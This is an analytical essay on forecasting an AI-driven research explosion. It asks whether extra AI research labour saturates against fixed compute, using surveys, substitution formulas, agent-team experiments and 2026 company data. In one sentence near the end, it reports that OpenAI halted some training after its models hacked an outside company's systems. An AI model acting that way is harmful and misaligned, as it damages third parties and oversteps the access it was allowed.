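Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median employee. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, higher than the 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected. For judgement about experiments alone, leaving out engineering skill, the median answer was 3.25.

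This is nearly the difference in talent between AutomatedCorp and SlowCorp, with NormalCorp somewhere between them. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed NormalCorp was halfway, so raising all its staff to the top level would gain it a factor of √6.25, or 2.5. But NormalCorp might lose a factor of 5 without its stars and gain a factor of only 1.25 by copying them. The survey can't rule this out because nobody asked about the present mix of staff.

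Kokotajlo and Lifland made three estimates for a company whose AI researchers all match its best human. Multiplying separate gains gave 417, which they considered too high. A calculation from the compute poll gave 26, and one based on Forethought's interviews gave 24. They were surprised that the last two were so close, and settled on 25.

The agreement between the two estimates isn't very strong evidence. Both include the same factor of 2.5 from the eight friends. Only the estimate of 26 includes a penalty for AI researchers who think alike, which roughly halves the result and which its authors call a wild guess. They replaced the forecast with a new model at the end of 2025.

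### Questions about smaller changes

For an earlier study, *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight people, including three who worked or had recently worked at large industry laboratories. Two expected AI to take over much of their engineering within five years, perhaps half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and one of the eight called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

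Three of Owen's participants raised compute as an obstacle because AI agents might be expensive to run and would compete with experiments for chips. This concern is about the expense of running AI labour and is not evidence that labour has stopped being useful. Owen points out that expectations about automating engineering don't translate directly into faster progress. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest because they predate today's research agents.

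METR's pilot survey asked for the probability that the pace of AI progress would more than triple after AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. A forecaster who thinks acceleration is capped at sixfold and one who thinks it has no cap could both give a high probability, so the question only identifies people who expect little acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. If neither input limits the other, the first two gains multiplied together should equal the third. With equal weights and a ρ of zero, 1.41 × 1.41 = 2. At a ρ of −0.4, the product is 1.91, but managers can't judge progress to within 5%, so the survey would miss a ceiling this moderate. It could detect an extreme one, because doubling either input alone would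 gain nothing at a laboratory where labour and compute can't replace each other at all.

### Experiments with compute budgets, scale and data

Ho and Whitfill want to replace such judgements with trials that assign compute budgets at random. Random assignment matters because laboratories normally give more chips to their best teams, which makes chips look more valuable than they are. Whitfill and Wu announced plans for randomised trials in 2025. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still described a trial that varies both labour and compute as ideal but expensive. Meanwhile, forecasters still assume how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Tadepalli's model, for instance, takes its elasticity of substitution from a range of 0 (no substitution) to 0.83 (a ρ of about −0.2).

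Ho and Whitfill's second proposal is to test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which Greenblatt and Davidson disagree about. Small runs can also understate how useful a method is at larger scales. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the transformer brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute, so a laboratory that had tested only small models might have rejected it.

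A good test therefore has to retest some rejected ideas as well as the promising ones, to estimate how many useful ideas the small tests missed. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas on a small model and 20 look promising. They retest those 20 on a model a hundred times larger, and 12 still help. They also retest 20 of the 80 rejected ideas, chosen at random, and find that one helps. That suggests about four useful ideas among all 80 rejects, so the small tests found 12 of the roughly 16 ideas that work at scale.

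Their third proposal is to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. Researchers could train models with each combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data. If new algorithms alone cut the compute needed threefold and new data alone cuts it fivefold, a fifteenfold cut from both together would mean the two work independently. Existing estimates rely on published models, where algorithms and data changed at the same time.

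Ho and Whitfill would consider a software-driven explosion less likely if most gains came from data, but this inference depends on where the data come from. One of Forethought's interviewees thought most AI workers would be best used to produce training data, which would make better data a product of research labour. Another pointed to robotics, where progress needs physical measurements that thinking alone can't supply. The experiment would be more informative if it also separated data that AI systems can generate from data that people have to collect.

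### What researchers have varied with AI agents

Cunningham and colleagues have AI agents in mind as the cheaper substitute for human staff. Several papers from 2026 vary how many agents work on a research task, how long they work or how they cooperate, but their designs don't isolate the effect of adding labour while holding experiment compute fixed.

*AIRA_2* (2026) divides a fixed budget of GPU-hours, each one graphics chip running for an hour, between the number of agents (N) and the hours they work (t). Its fitted formula is

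score = 100 × g / (g + 1), with g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1).

The constants α, β and γ come from the system's results. For a budget of C GPU-hours, the best number of agents is √(γC/β), so quadrupling the budget doubles both the best number of agents and the time each one works. If β and γ were equal, the best split would be 8 agents for 8 hours with 64 GPU-hours, and 16 agents for 16 hours with 256.

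This is useful evidence that neither parallel nor serial work alone is the best use of a growing budget. But every additional agent-hour comes with an additional GPU-hour, so the ratio of labour to compute never changes, and the same curve could appear whether or not labour was close to saturation.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) keeps computing time fixed and varies how agents organise their work. It compares a single agent with parallel agents that combine their results afterwards, and with a team of specialists that consult each other before running anything. The team's work broke more easily because several agents contributed to the same code, but with more computing time the team could manage complex redesigns. Short and long trials could therefore favour different ways of organising agents.

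Cooperation can also make results worse. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents tried to speed up kernels, the small programs that do calculations on a graphics chip. Kernels from agents that shared experience and had specialised roles took 1.9–27.5% less time than those from independent agents, and 1.3–33.9% less time than those from agents that shared experience without roles. Both ranges cover the same seven comparisons, so in at least one of them, kernels from agents that shared experience without roles must have taken at least about 10% longer than those from independent agents.

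*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares ways to use up to 100 agents, the largest groups in these experiments. If all the agents work alone and only the best result counts, returns diminish quickly. With normally distributed scores, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is only 2.5 above it. Putting all the agents in one big team improves the quality of the attempt but leaves only one to choose from. Several medium-sized teams working in parallel did better than either, and their advantage over lone agents grew with the budget.

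The evidence for large teams is limited, since teams of more than ten worked on only four tasks, with one to five runs at each size. Choosing the best result was also easy because the tasks had an automatic check. In frontier research, identifying which of ten teams had the best idea might take a large training run.

These results are mostly about how much labour a given number of agents provides. A trial with a hundred badly organised agents would understate what a hundred researchers can do with fixed compute.

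### Why a hundredfold increase is easier to measure than a fourfold one

Suppose a laboratory gives every group the same starting model, the same number of chips for experiments and a week to improve the model. Some groups have one agent, while others have 4, 10 or 100. The laboratory assigns group sizes at random and runs the agents on separate chips, so adding agents doesn't reduce the number of chips available for experiments. With equal weights, the constant-elasticity formula predicts the following progress, in multiples of one agent's progress.

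| Agents in the group | ρ = 0 (no ceiling) | ρ = −0.2 (ceiling of 32) | ρ = −0.4 (ceiling of about 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

The three cases are hard to distinguish with groups of four agents. Suppose chance typically makes one group's progress differ from the average by a factor of about 1.6. The laboratory would then need about 1,700 groups of four, and as many single agents for comparison, to have an 80% chance of telling a ρ of zero from −0.2. With a hundred agents per group, about 15 of each would be enough.

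An experiment with fifteen groups of a hundred people would take 1,500 researchers away from their normal work, and no laboratory is likely to agree to that. Running the same experiment with AI agents would mainly require computing time.

But these sample sizes are right only if labour and compute have equal weights. If the weights are unknown, sixfold progress from a hundred agents could mean either that ρ is −0.2 or that there is no ceiling and labour has less weight than compute. The groups of ten agents can separate these explanations. Without a ceiling, each tenfold increase in labour would multiply progress by about 2.4. At a ρ of −0.2, the first increase would multiply it by 2.8 and the second by 2.2. Detecting that difference would take about 190 groups at each of the three levels, or about 65 if ρ is −0.4.

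The laboratory could save money by cutting compute instead of adding agents. If research has constant returns to scale, a single agent with a hundredth of the chips should make 0.10, 0.06 or 0.04 times the usual progress at the three values of ρ. However, these trials couldn't measure the losses from coordinating a large group, and the full compute budget would have to be large enough for a meaningful experiment to run on a hundredth of it.

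### What could spoil the larger test

Agents that are weaker than human researchers could make labour look saturated when it isn't. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, progress typically levelled off after about nine hours. By then the agents were losing track of their work and spending the extra compute on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the agents needed more compute. A simple check is to give some groups more compute once they plateau. If their progress doesn't pick up, compute wasn't the limit.

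Weak agents could also distort the result in the other direction. If one agent's code usually fails, a group of a hundred gains a lot just by catching mistakes that a competent researcher would never make. The laboratory should repeat the trial with a stronger model and see whether the gain from extra agents changes.

One problem with toy tasks is that many have a maximum score. In *AIRA_2*'s formula, doubling g from 9 to 18 raises the score only from 90 to about 95, so a large improvement looks like a plateau. The laboratory can avoid this by measuring how long a single agent would need to reach the same result.

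The second is that testing takes almost no compute, which makes extra labour look more useful than it would be in a frontier laboratory. The laboratory running the experiment could imitate the frontier by making the final model large enough that training it once takes 1% of each group's budget. Each group could then run at most a hundred full-size experiments, as in the earlier examples. This would make full-size experiments scarce, as near-frontier experiments are, but it couldn't reveal methods that work only in much larger models.

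A week may also be too short for a hundred agents to adapt their methods to sharing one agent's chips. For example, they might write better tools for predicting the results of large runs from small ones, which would slow them down at first but help later. The laboratory could run several rounds, let each group keep its tools and records between them, and give the single agents the same number of rounds. If the larger groups' advantage is still growing in the last round, the measured speed-up is too low.

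## Combining the estimates and checking them against 2026

Interviews, polls, formulas and thought experiments have produced speed-up estimates from 2-fold to 417-fold, which a forecaster has to combine into one. Forethought tried to do this in 2025 for its scenario in which research labour increases 900-fold. Davidson and Houlden listed six ways to estimate how much faster software progress would be in that scenario than it was between 2020 and 2024.

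| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five researchers' direct answers | 10 |
| The same five researchers' answers about separate gains | 28 |
| Poll about working with a tenth of the compute | 21 |
| List of specific gains in the supplement to *AI 2027* | 5 for AI that matches the best human coders, 417 for AI that matches the best human researchers |
| Thought experiment about a slower, smaller company | Large, but no number |
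| Cobb-Douglas formula | 15 |

They settled on a speed-up of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, and treated every doubling within that range as equally likely. This implies a probability of about 15% that the speed-up is below 3, and about 17% that it is above 20, Greenblatt's best guess for AutomatedCorp.

The estimates of 5 and 417 are for different companies. AI that codes as well as the best humans but has weaker research judgement is fairly close to the 900-fold scenario. Including the 417 raises the geometric mean of the estimates from about 13 to about 24, so a forecaster has to decide which company to forecast before averaging them.

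### How many separate estimates there are

The six methods come from a small group of people. The same five researchers supplied the estimates of 10 and 28. Kokotajlo and Lifland produced the estimate of 21 and the list of specific gains, and Lifland also helped write the thought experiment. Forethought chose the interviewees and the values in the formula.

Averaging reduces error much less when the estimates share their mistakes. If c is the correlation between the errors of any two estimates, then

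effective number of estimates = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c).

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.5 carry only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 3, the average of five independent estimates would be wrong by a factor of about 1.6, but with a correlation of 0.5 the factor is about 2.3. Nobody knows the real correlation, though 0.5 doesn't seem high for estimates with so many people in common.

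The overlap has little effect on the central value. If we average the two numbers from the interviews, average the two from Kokotajlo and Lifland, and combine the results with the formula's 15, we get about 14 instead of 13. The overlap mainly means that we should be less confident in either number.

The Cobb-Douglas formula and the calculation from the compute poll also share the assumption that there is no ceiling, so their agreement isn't evidence against one. The list of specific gains, which gives the lowest number in the table, is more useful here because each item includes an attempt to allow for compute bottlenecks.

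### Why the median is 8 and not 13

Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate because weaker AI systems will probably make many of the easier discoveries before full automation. Forethought doesn't derive the 8 from the table and describes the choice as conservative.

This adjustment is reasonable for estimating how fast software will improve on the day automation is complete, but it is irrelevant to saturation. Even if the remaining discoveries are harder, extra labour could still let a laboratory achieve fifteen times what its human staff would on the same problems. The unadjusted estimates are therefore the appropriate ones for judging saturation.

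It isn't even clear whether the adjustment raises or lowers the overall forecast. Davidson and Houlden ran another version of their simulation in which AI gradually speeds up research over five years. This version includes the earlier progress, so they no longer had to account for it by lowering r (the returns to research) or the distance to the limits of software. The chance of fitting ten years of AI progress into one year rose from 17% to 32%. They think the less cautious inputs caused the rise.

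A common criticism of such models is that their formal presentation hides guesswork. Davidson and Houlden run their model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges they chose, and in 57% of the runs at least three years of progress happen within one year. That figure depends on answers from five researchers and on guesses about the limits of software, though a reader could easily mistake it for a measurement. Doubling the initial speed-up makes everything afterwards happen twice as fast, so the sixteenfold range for that input, from 2 to 32, produces a sixteenfold range in the timing.

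Forethought itself warns of "garbage in, garbage out", rounds its main results to one significant figure, and says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers. The simulation is only a few lines long, and anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and rerun it. The criticism is a good reason to use wider ranges and distrust the percentages, but a forecaster who abandoned the calculation would still have to guess the same inputs, and also guess what they imply.

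The 57% also applies only if full automation has already happened, nobody pauses the work for safety, and no humans slow it down. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. These forecasts can be compatible with Forethought's. For example, someone who sees a 30% chance of full automation by 2029, and a 60% chance of a large acceleration if it happens, would give an 18% chance of both.

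### Choosing an average

A smooth range from 2 to 32 poorly represents the view of someone who is undecided about whether compute imposes a low ceiling. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a ceiling limits the speed-up to 3 times, and a 70% chance that there is no ceiling and research goes 15 times faster. The median is 15, the arithmetic mean is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 15 = 11.4, and the geometric mean is 3^0.3 × 15^0.7 = 9.3.

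These averages have different uses. The median gives a level that the speed-up is at least as likely as not to reach. The arithmetic mean gives the expected amount of progress in a fixed short period, so the forecaster should expect 11.4 ordinary months' worth of software progress in the first month. The geometric mean averages the number of doublings and suits a forecaster who will multiply the result by other uncertain factors, such as a discount for the time people spend checking AI's work.

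None of the three gives the expected wait for a particular milestone. An ordinary year's progress would take about 122 days at 3 times the pace and 24 days at 15 times. Weighting these waits by 0.3 and 0.7 gives an expected wait of about 53 days, the same as at a steady speed-up of 6.8, the weighted harmonic mean. Dividing a year by the weighted arithmetic mean, 11.4, would give only 32 days.

| Chance of the threefold ceiling | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
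|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| 30% | 15 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 3 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 4.4 |

The median is 15 whether the ceiling has a probability of 10% or 30%, but it drops to 3 once the ceiling becomes more likely than not. Two forecasters who give the ceiling 45% and 55% hold almost the same view, yet their medians would differ by a factor of five. A geometric mean of 9.3 avoids that jump, but the forecaster doesn't expect a speed-up near 9 with or without the ceiling. Someone preparing safety procedures should plan for both 3 and 15, and any average is best reported with the probabilities.

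### How much faster research should already be

The forecaster should change the 30% estimate only after seeing something that is more likely, or less likely, with a ceiling than without one. An observation that is twice as likely without a ceiling would reduce the estimate to about 18%. AI systems did much more research work in 2026 than in earlier years, so that year is a natural place to look for such an observation.

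The increase in labour seems substantial but is hard to measure. METR's survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic reports larger gains. In a March 2026 poll described in its *When AI builds itself*, 130 research staff gave a median estimate of about four times as much output as they would have had without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it expects that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

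If we put these gains into the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights and compute held fixed, a ceiling of 3 requires ρ to be about −0.63.

| Increase in research labour | Pace with no ceiling | Pace with a ceiling of 3 | Pace if labour is fully saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 4 times | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 8 times | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1 |

Even if Anthropic's staff were right about the fourfold gain, the formula predicts a pace of 2.0 without a ceiling and 1.7 with a low one. A laboratory that found no sustained doubling of its pace would therefore have learnt very little about the ceiling. It would have somewhat better evidence for complete saturation, but only if it could measure the pace precisely enough to rule out a 40% rise.

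Another reason for caution with the fourfold figure is that researchers share a limited supply of chips. One researcher with a good AI assistant might run four times as many experiments by using chips that colleagues would otherwise have used, but not everyone can do this at once. Each respondent could therefore be right about their own output if their colleagues' habits stayed the same, while the whole company moves much less than four times as fast.

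### AI's growing share of the work

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company also published an index of how much of its research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working entirely alone). At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4. Anthropic found no area at level 5.

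These shares would rise whether or not labour was saturated, because letting AI write the code saves labour either way. The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and without supervision, and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. With no ceiling, research would go about 16% faster. The real effect could be smaller because people still supervise the AI, or larger because AI also helps with the other three quarters.

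The number of agents is even harder to interpret. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that over 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August. Suppose NormalCorp added 30,000 agents to its 4,000 people, and each agent was as fast and as good as a person. After the usual discount for duplicated work, labour would be 3.6 times as large, and with no ceiling research would go 1.9 times as fast. If the agents are weaker than people, as they probably are at choosing what to work on, the gain should be smaller.

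Anthropic's tests show that the agents are weak in judgement. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code for training a small model run about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times faster. Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher was about to go down a wrong path, and the model proposed a better next step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already good, models did better only about 20% of the time. Because of its poor judgement, AI labour of this kind could have little effect on the overall pace, even at a laboratory where better researchers would help greatly.

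How companies divide their chips is better evidence. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If extra labour added nothing, managers would have no reason to move chips from experiments to coding agents, so this shift is moderate evidence against complete saturation. It isn't stronger because the share must have started at 1% or less to grow 100-fold, and some of the agents may have replaced people's work rather than added to it. The shift also can't rule out a ceiling of 3, since a laboratory far below that ceiling would still find more labour useful.

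Anthropic's internal bottlenecks give mixed evidence on whether labour or chips limit its research. The company says that people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Reviewing is research labour, so this suggests that some kinds of labour are still scarce. Staff also have far more ideas than they can pursue, but it isn't clear whether they lack time or chips. The company adds that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute, which is what a sceptic would expect shortly before chips start to determine the pace of research.

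### Progress in the models themselves

If AI labour is speeding up research, models should eventually improve faster. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

AI labour can't explain much of the acceleration, though, because most of it came first. Anthropic says its best model could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. That is about 4.5 doublings in the first year and 3 in the second. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, came out in February 2025, so the faster growth happened before AI wrote much of Anthropic's code. However, three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and METR can barely measure the newest models with its present tasks.

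Growing compute makes the comparison difficult. Suppose a laboratory's research labour grows fourfold while its experiment compute grows threefold. If labour and compute have equal weights and there is no ceiling on labour's contribution, research speeds up by a factor of √(4 × 3), or about 3.5. If labour is completely saturated, so that only added compute speeds up research, the factor is 3. Nobody could tell these apart from the outside. With fixed compute, the factors would be 2 and 1.

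Any remaining acceleration can go unnoticed if discoveries are also getting harder. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both tripled each year, and effort has to keep tripling just to keep efficiency improving at that rate. If AI doubled research effort over eighteen months on top of this growth, and effort kept growing that fast, efficiency would eventually improve about 4.8-fold a year instead of threefold. That change would be hard to see because existing estimates of the yearly improvement range from 1.5-fold, for the main stage of training in small models, to 10-fold, for all of software.

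For the same reasons, even a steady yearly rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would fit both views. Near saturation, the index would rise because companies keep buying chips, while far from saturation, AI's contribution might only make up for the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. Pauses in training also slow progress, but that kind of slowdown isn't evidence about the value of labour. Ghaffary reports, for example, that OpenAI stopped some training after its models hacked an outside company's systems.

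A visible acceleration could also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI helps most with tasks that are easy to check. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them 50 times cheaper. The total cost falls by almost half, which would look like a breakthrough, but making the same process another 50 times cheaper would save almost nothing. An observer might take the spurt as proof that labour is far from saturation, then take its end as proof that labour is close to saturation, when the easy improvements in one part of the work had just run out.

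### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether better AI now improves research enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. The calculation has three steps:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at about the same rate, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.
2. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points, judging by how scores rise with training compute.
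3. The loop therefore sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again, which requires each point to add about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the gains since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025. They note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and they assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of the period and a fourfold gain by the end. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

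They think the 9% is too high. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and it applies to people's work, not to research effort as a whole. If labour has half the weight in research and there is no ceiling, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which is growth of about 4% per point over the 16 points. To reach the threshold over the same range, research effort would have had to grow roughly tenfold, and labour roughly a hundredfold. The poll was also about Mythos Preview, while the score is for Opus 4.8.

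The average over 16 points could still hide a recent change. Suppose AI had raised output by half after the first ten points and fourfold after all sixteen. Each of the first ten points would have added about 4%, but each of the last six would have added about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the return on each point is increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is therefore better evidence about the past two years than about the next two.

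The percentage could also become a useful test for saturation. If chips came to limit the pace of research, each additional percentage point would add less to research output, even as staff reported that AI was saving them more time. So far, the evidence that the percentage is rising comes mostly from these reported time savings and from growing use of AI. Both could keep increasing after saturation, so the test requires measuring research output directly.

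### Measurements that would help

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and the consequences. The measures are meant mainly to track automation and human oversight, but several would also help assess saturation if laboratories reported them together.

| Measure | Near saturation | Far from saturation | Main difficulty |
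|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Follows the growth of experiment compute | Speeds up when AI labour grows, even if experiment compute doesn't | Better data and larger training runs can also cause it |
| Division of compute between experiments and AI researchers | Managers move chips back to experiments | Managers keep moving chips to AI researchers | Companies have to classify each use |
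| How researchers spend their time | More waiting for results | More directing and checking of AI's work | Software can't record thinking away from the screen |

Chan and colleagues don't list waiting among the activities for the time records, so a laboratory would have to add it. They think software could automatically classify what is on researchers' screens, although staff may object to the loss of privacy.

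Two of their other measures are harder to use for this purpose. One is a falling number of researchers, which they suggest could be a sign of automation, but a company might also stop hiring because additional people no longer help. The other is compute's share of research spending, which should rise as AI replaces staff but could also rise if experiments become the scarce input. To tell these explanations apart, the company would have to report compute for running AI researchers separately from compute for experiments.

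Some of this information is starting to appear. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic released its 26% figure with three measurements meant to convey the pace of AI development. Mint adds that in one week of July, about 6% of the company's research compute went to safety work, or about 12% counting only research that AI carried out. A similar breakdown of research compute into experiments and AI labour, repeated every few months, would be much more useful here. Companies may consider such figures commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

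The most informative period would be one in which research labour and experiment compute stopped growing together. A late delivery of chips, for example, could leave a laboratory with the same experiment compute for six months while its AI researchers became several times more productive. If the laboratory measured efficiency before and after, it could see whether progress sped up anyway. One such episode would be a rough test, since the new AI systems might also be better at choosing experiments. But with labour up fourfold and compute unchanged, the laboratory would only have to distinguish a doubled pace from no change, which is easier than distinguishing 3.5 from 3.
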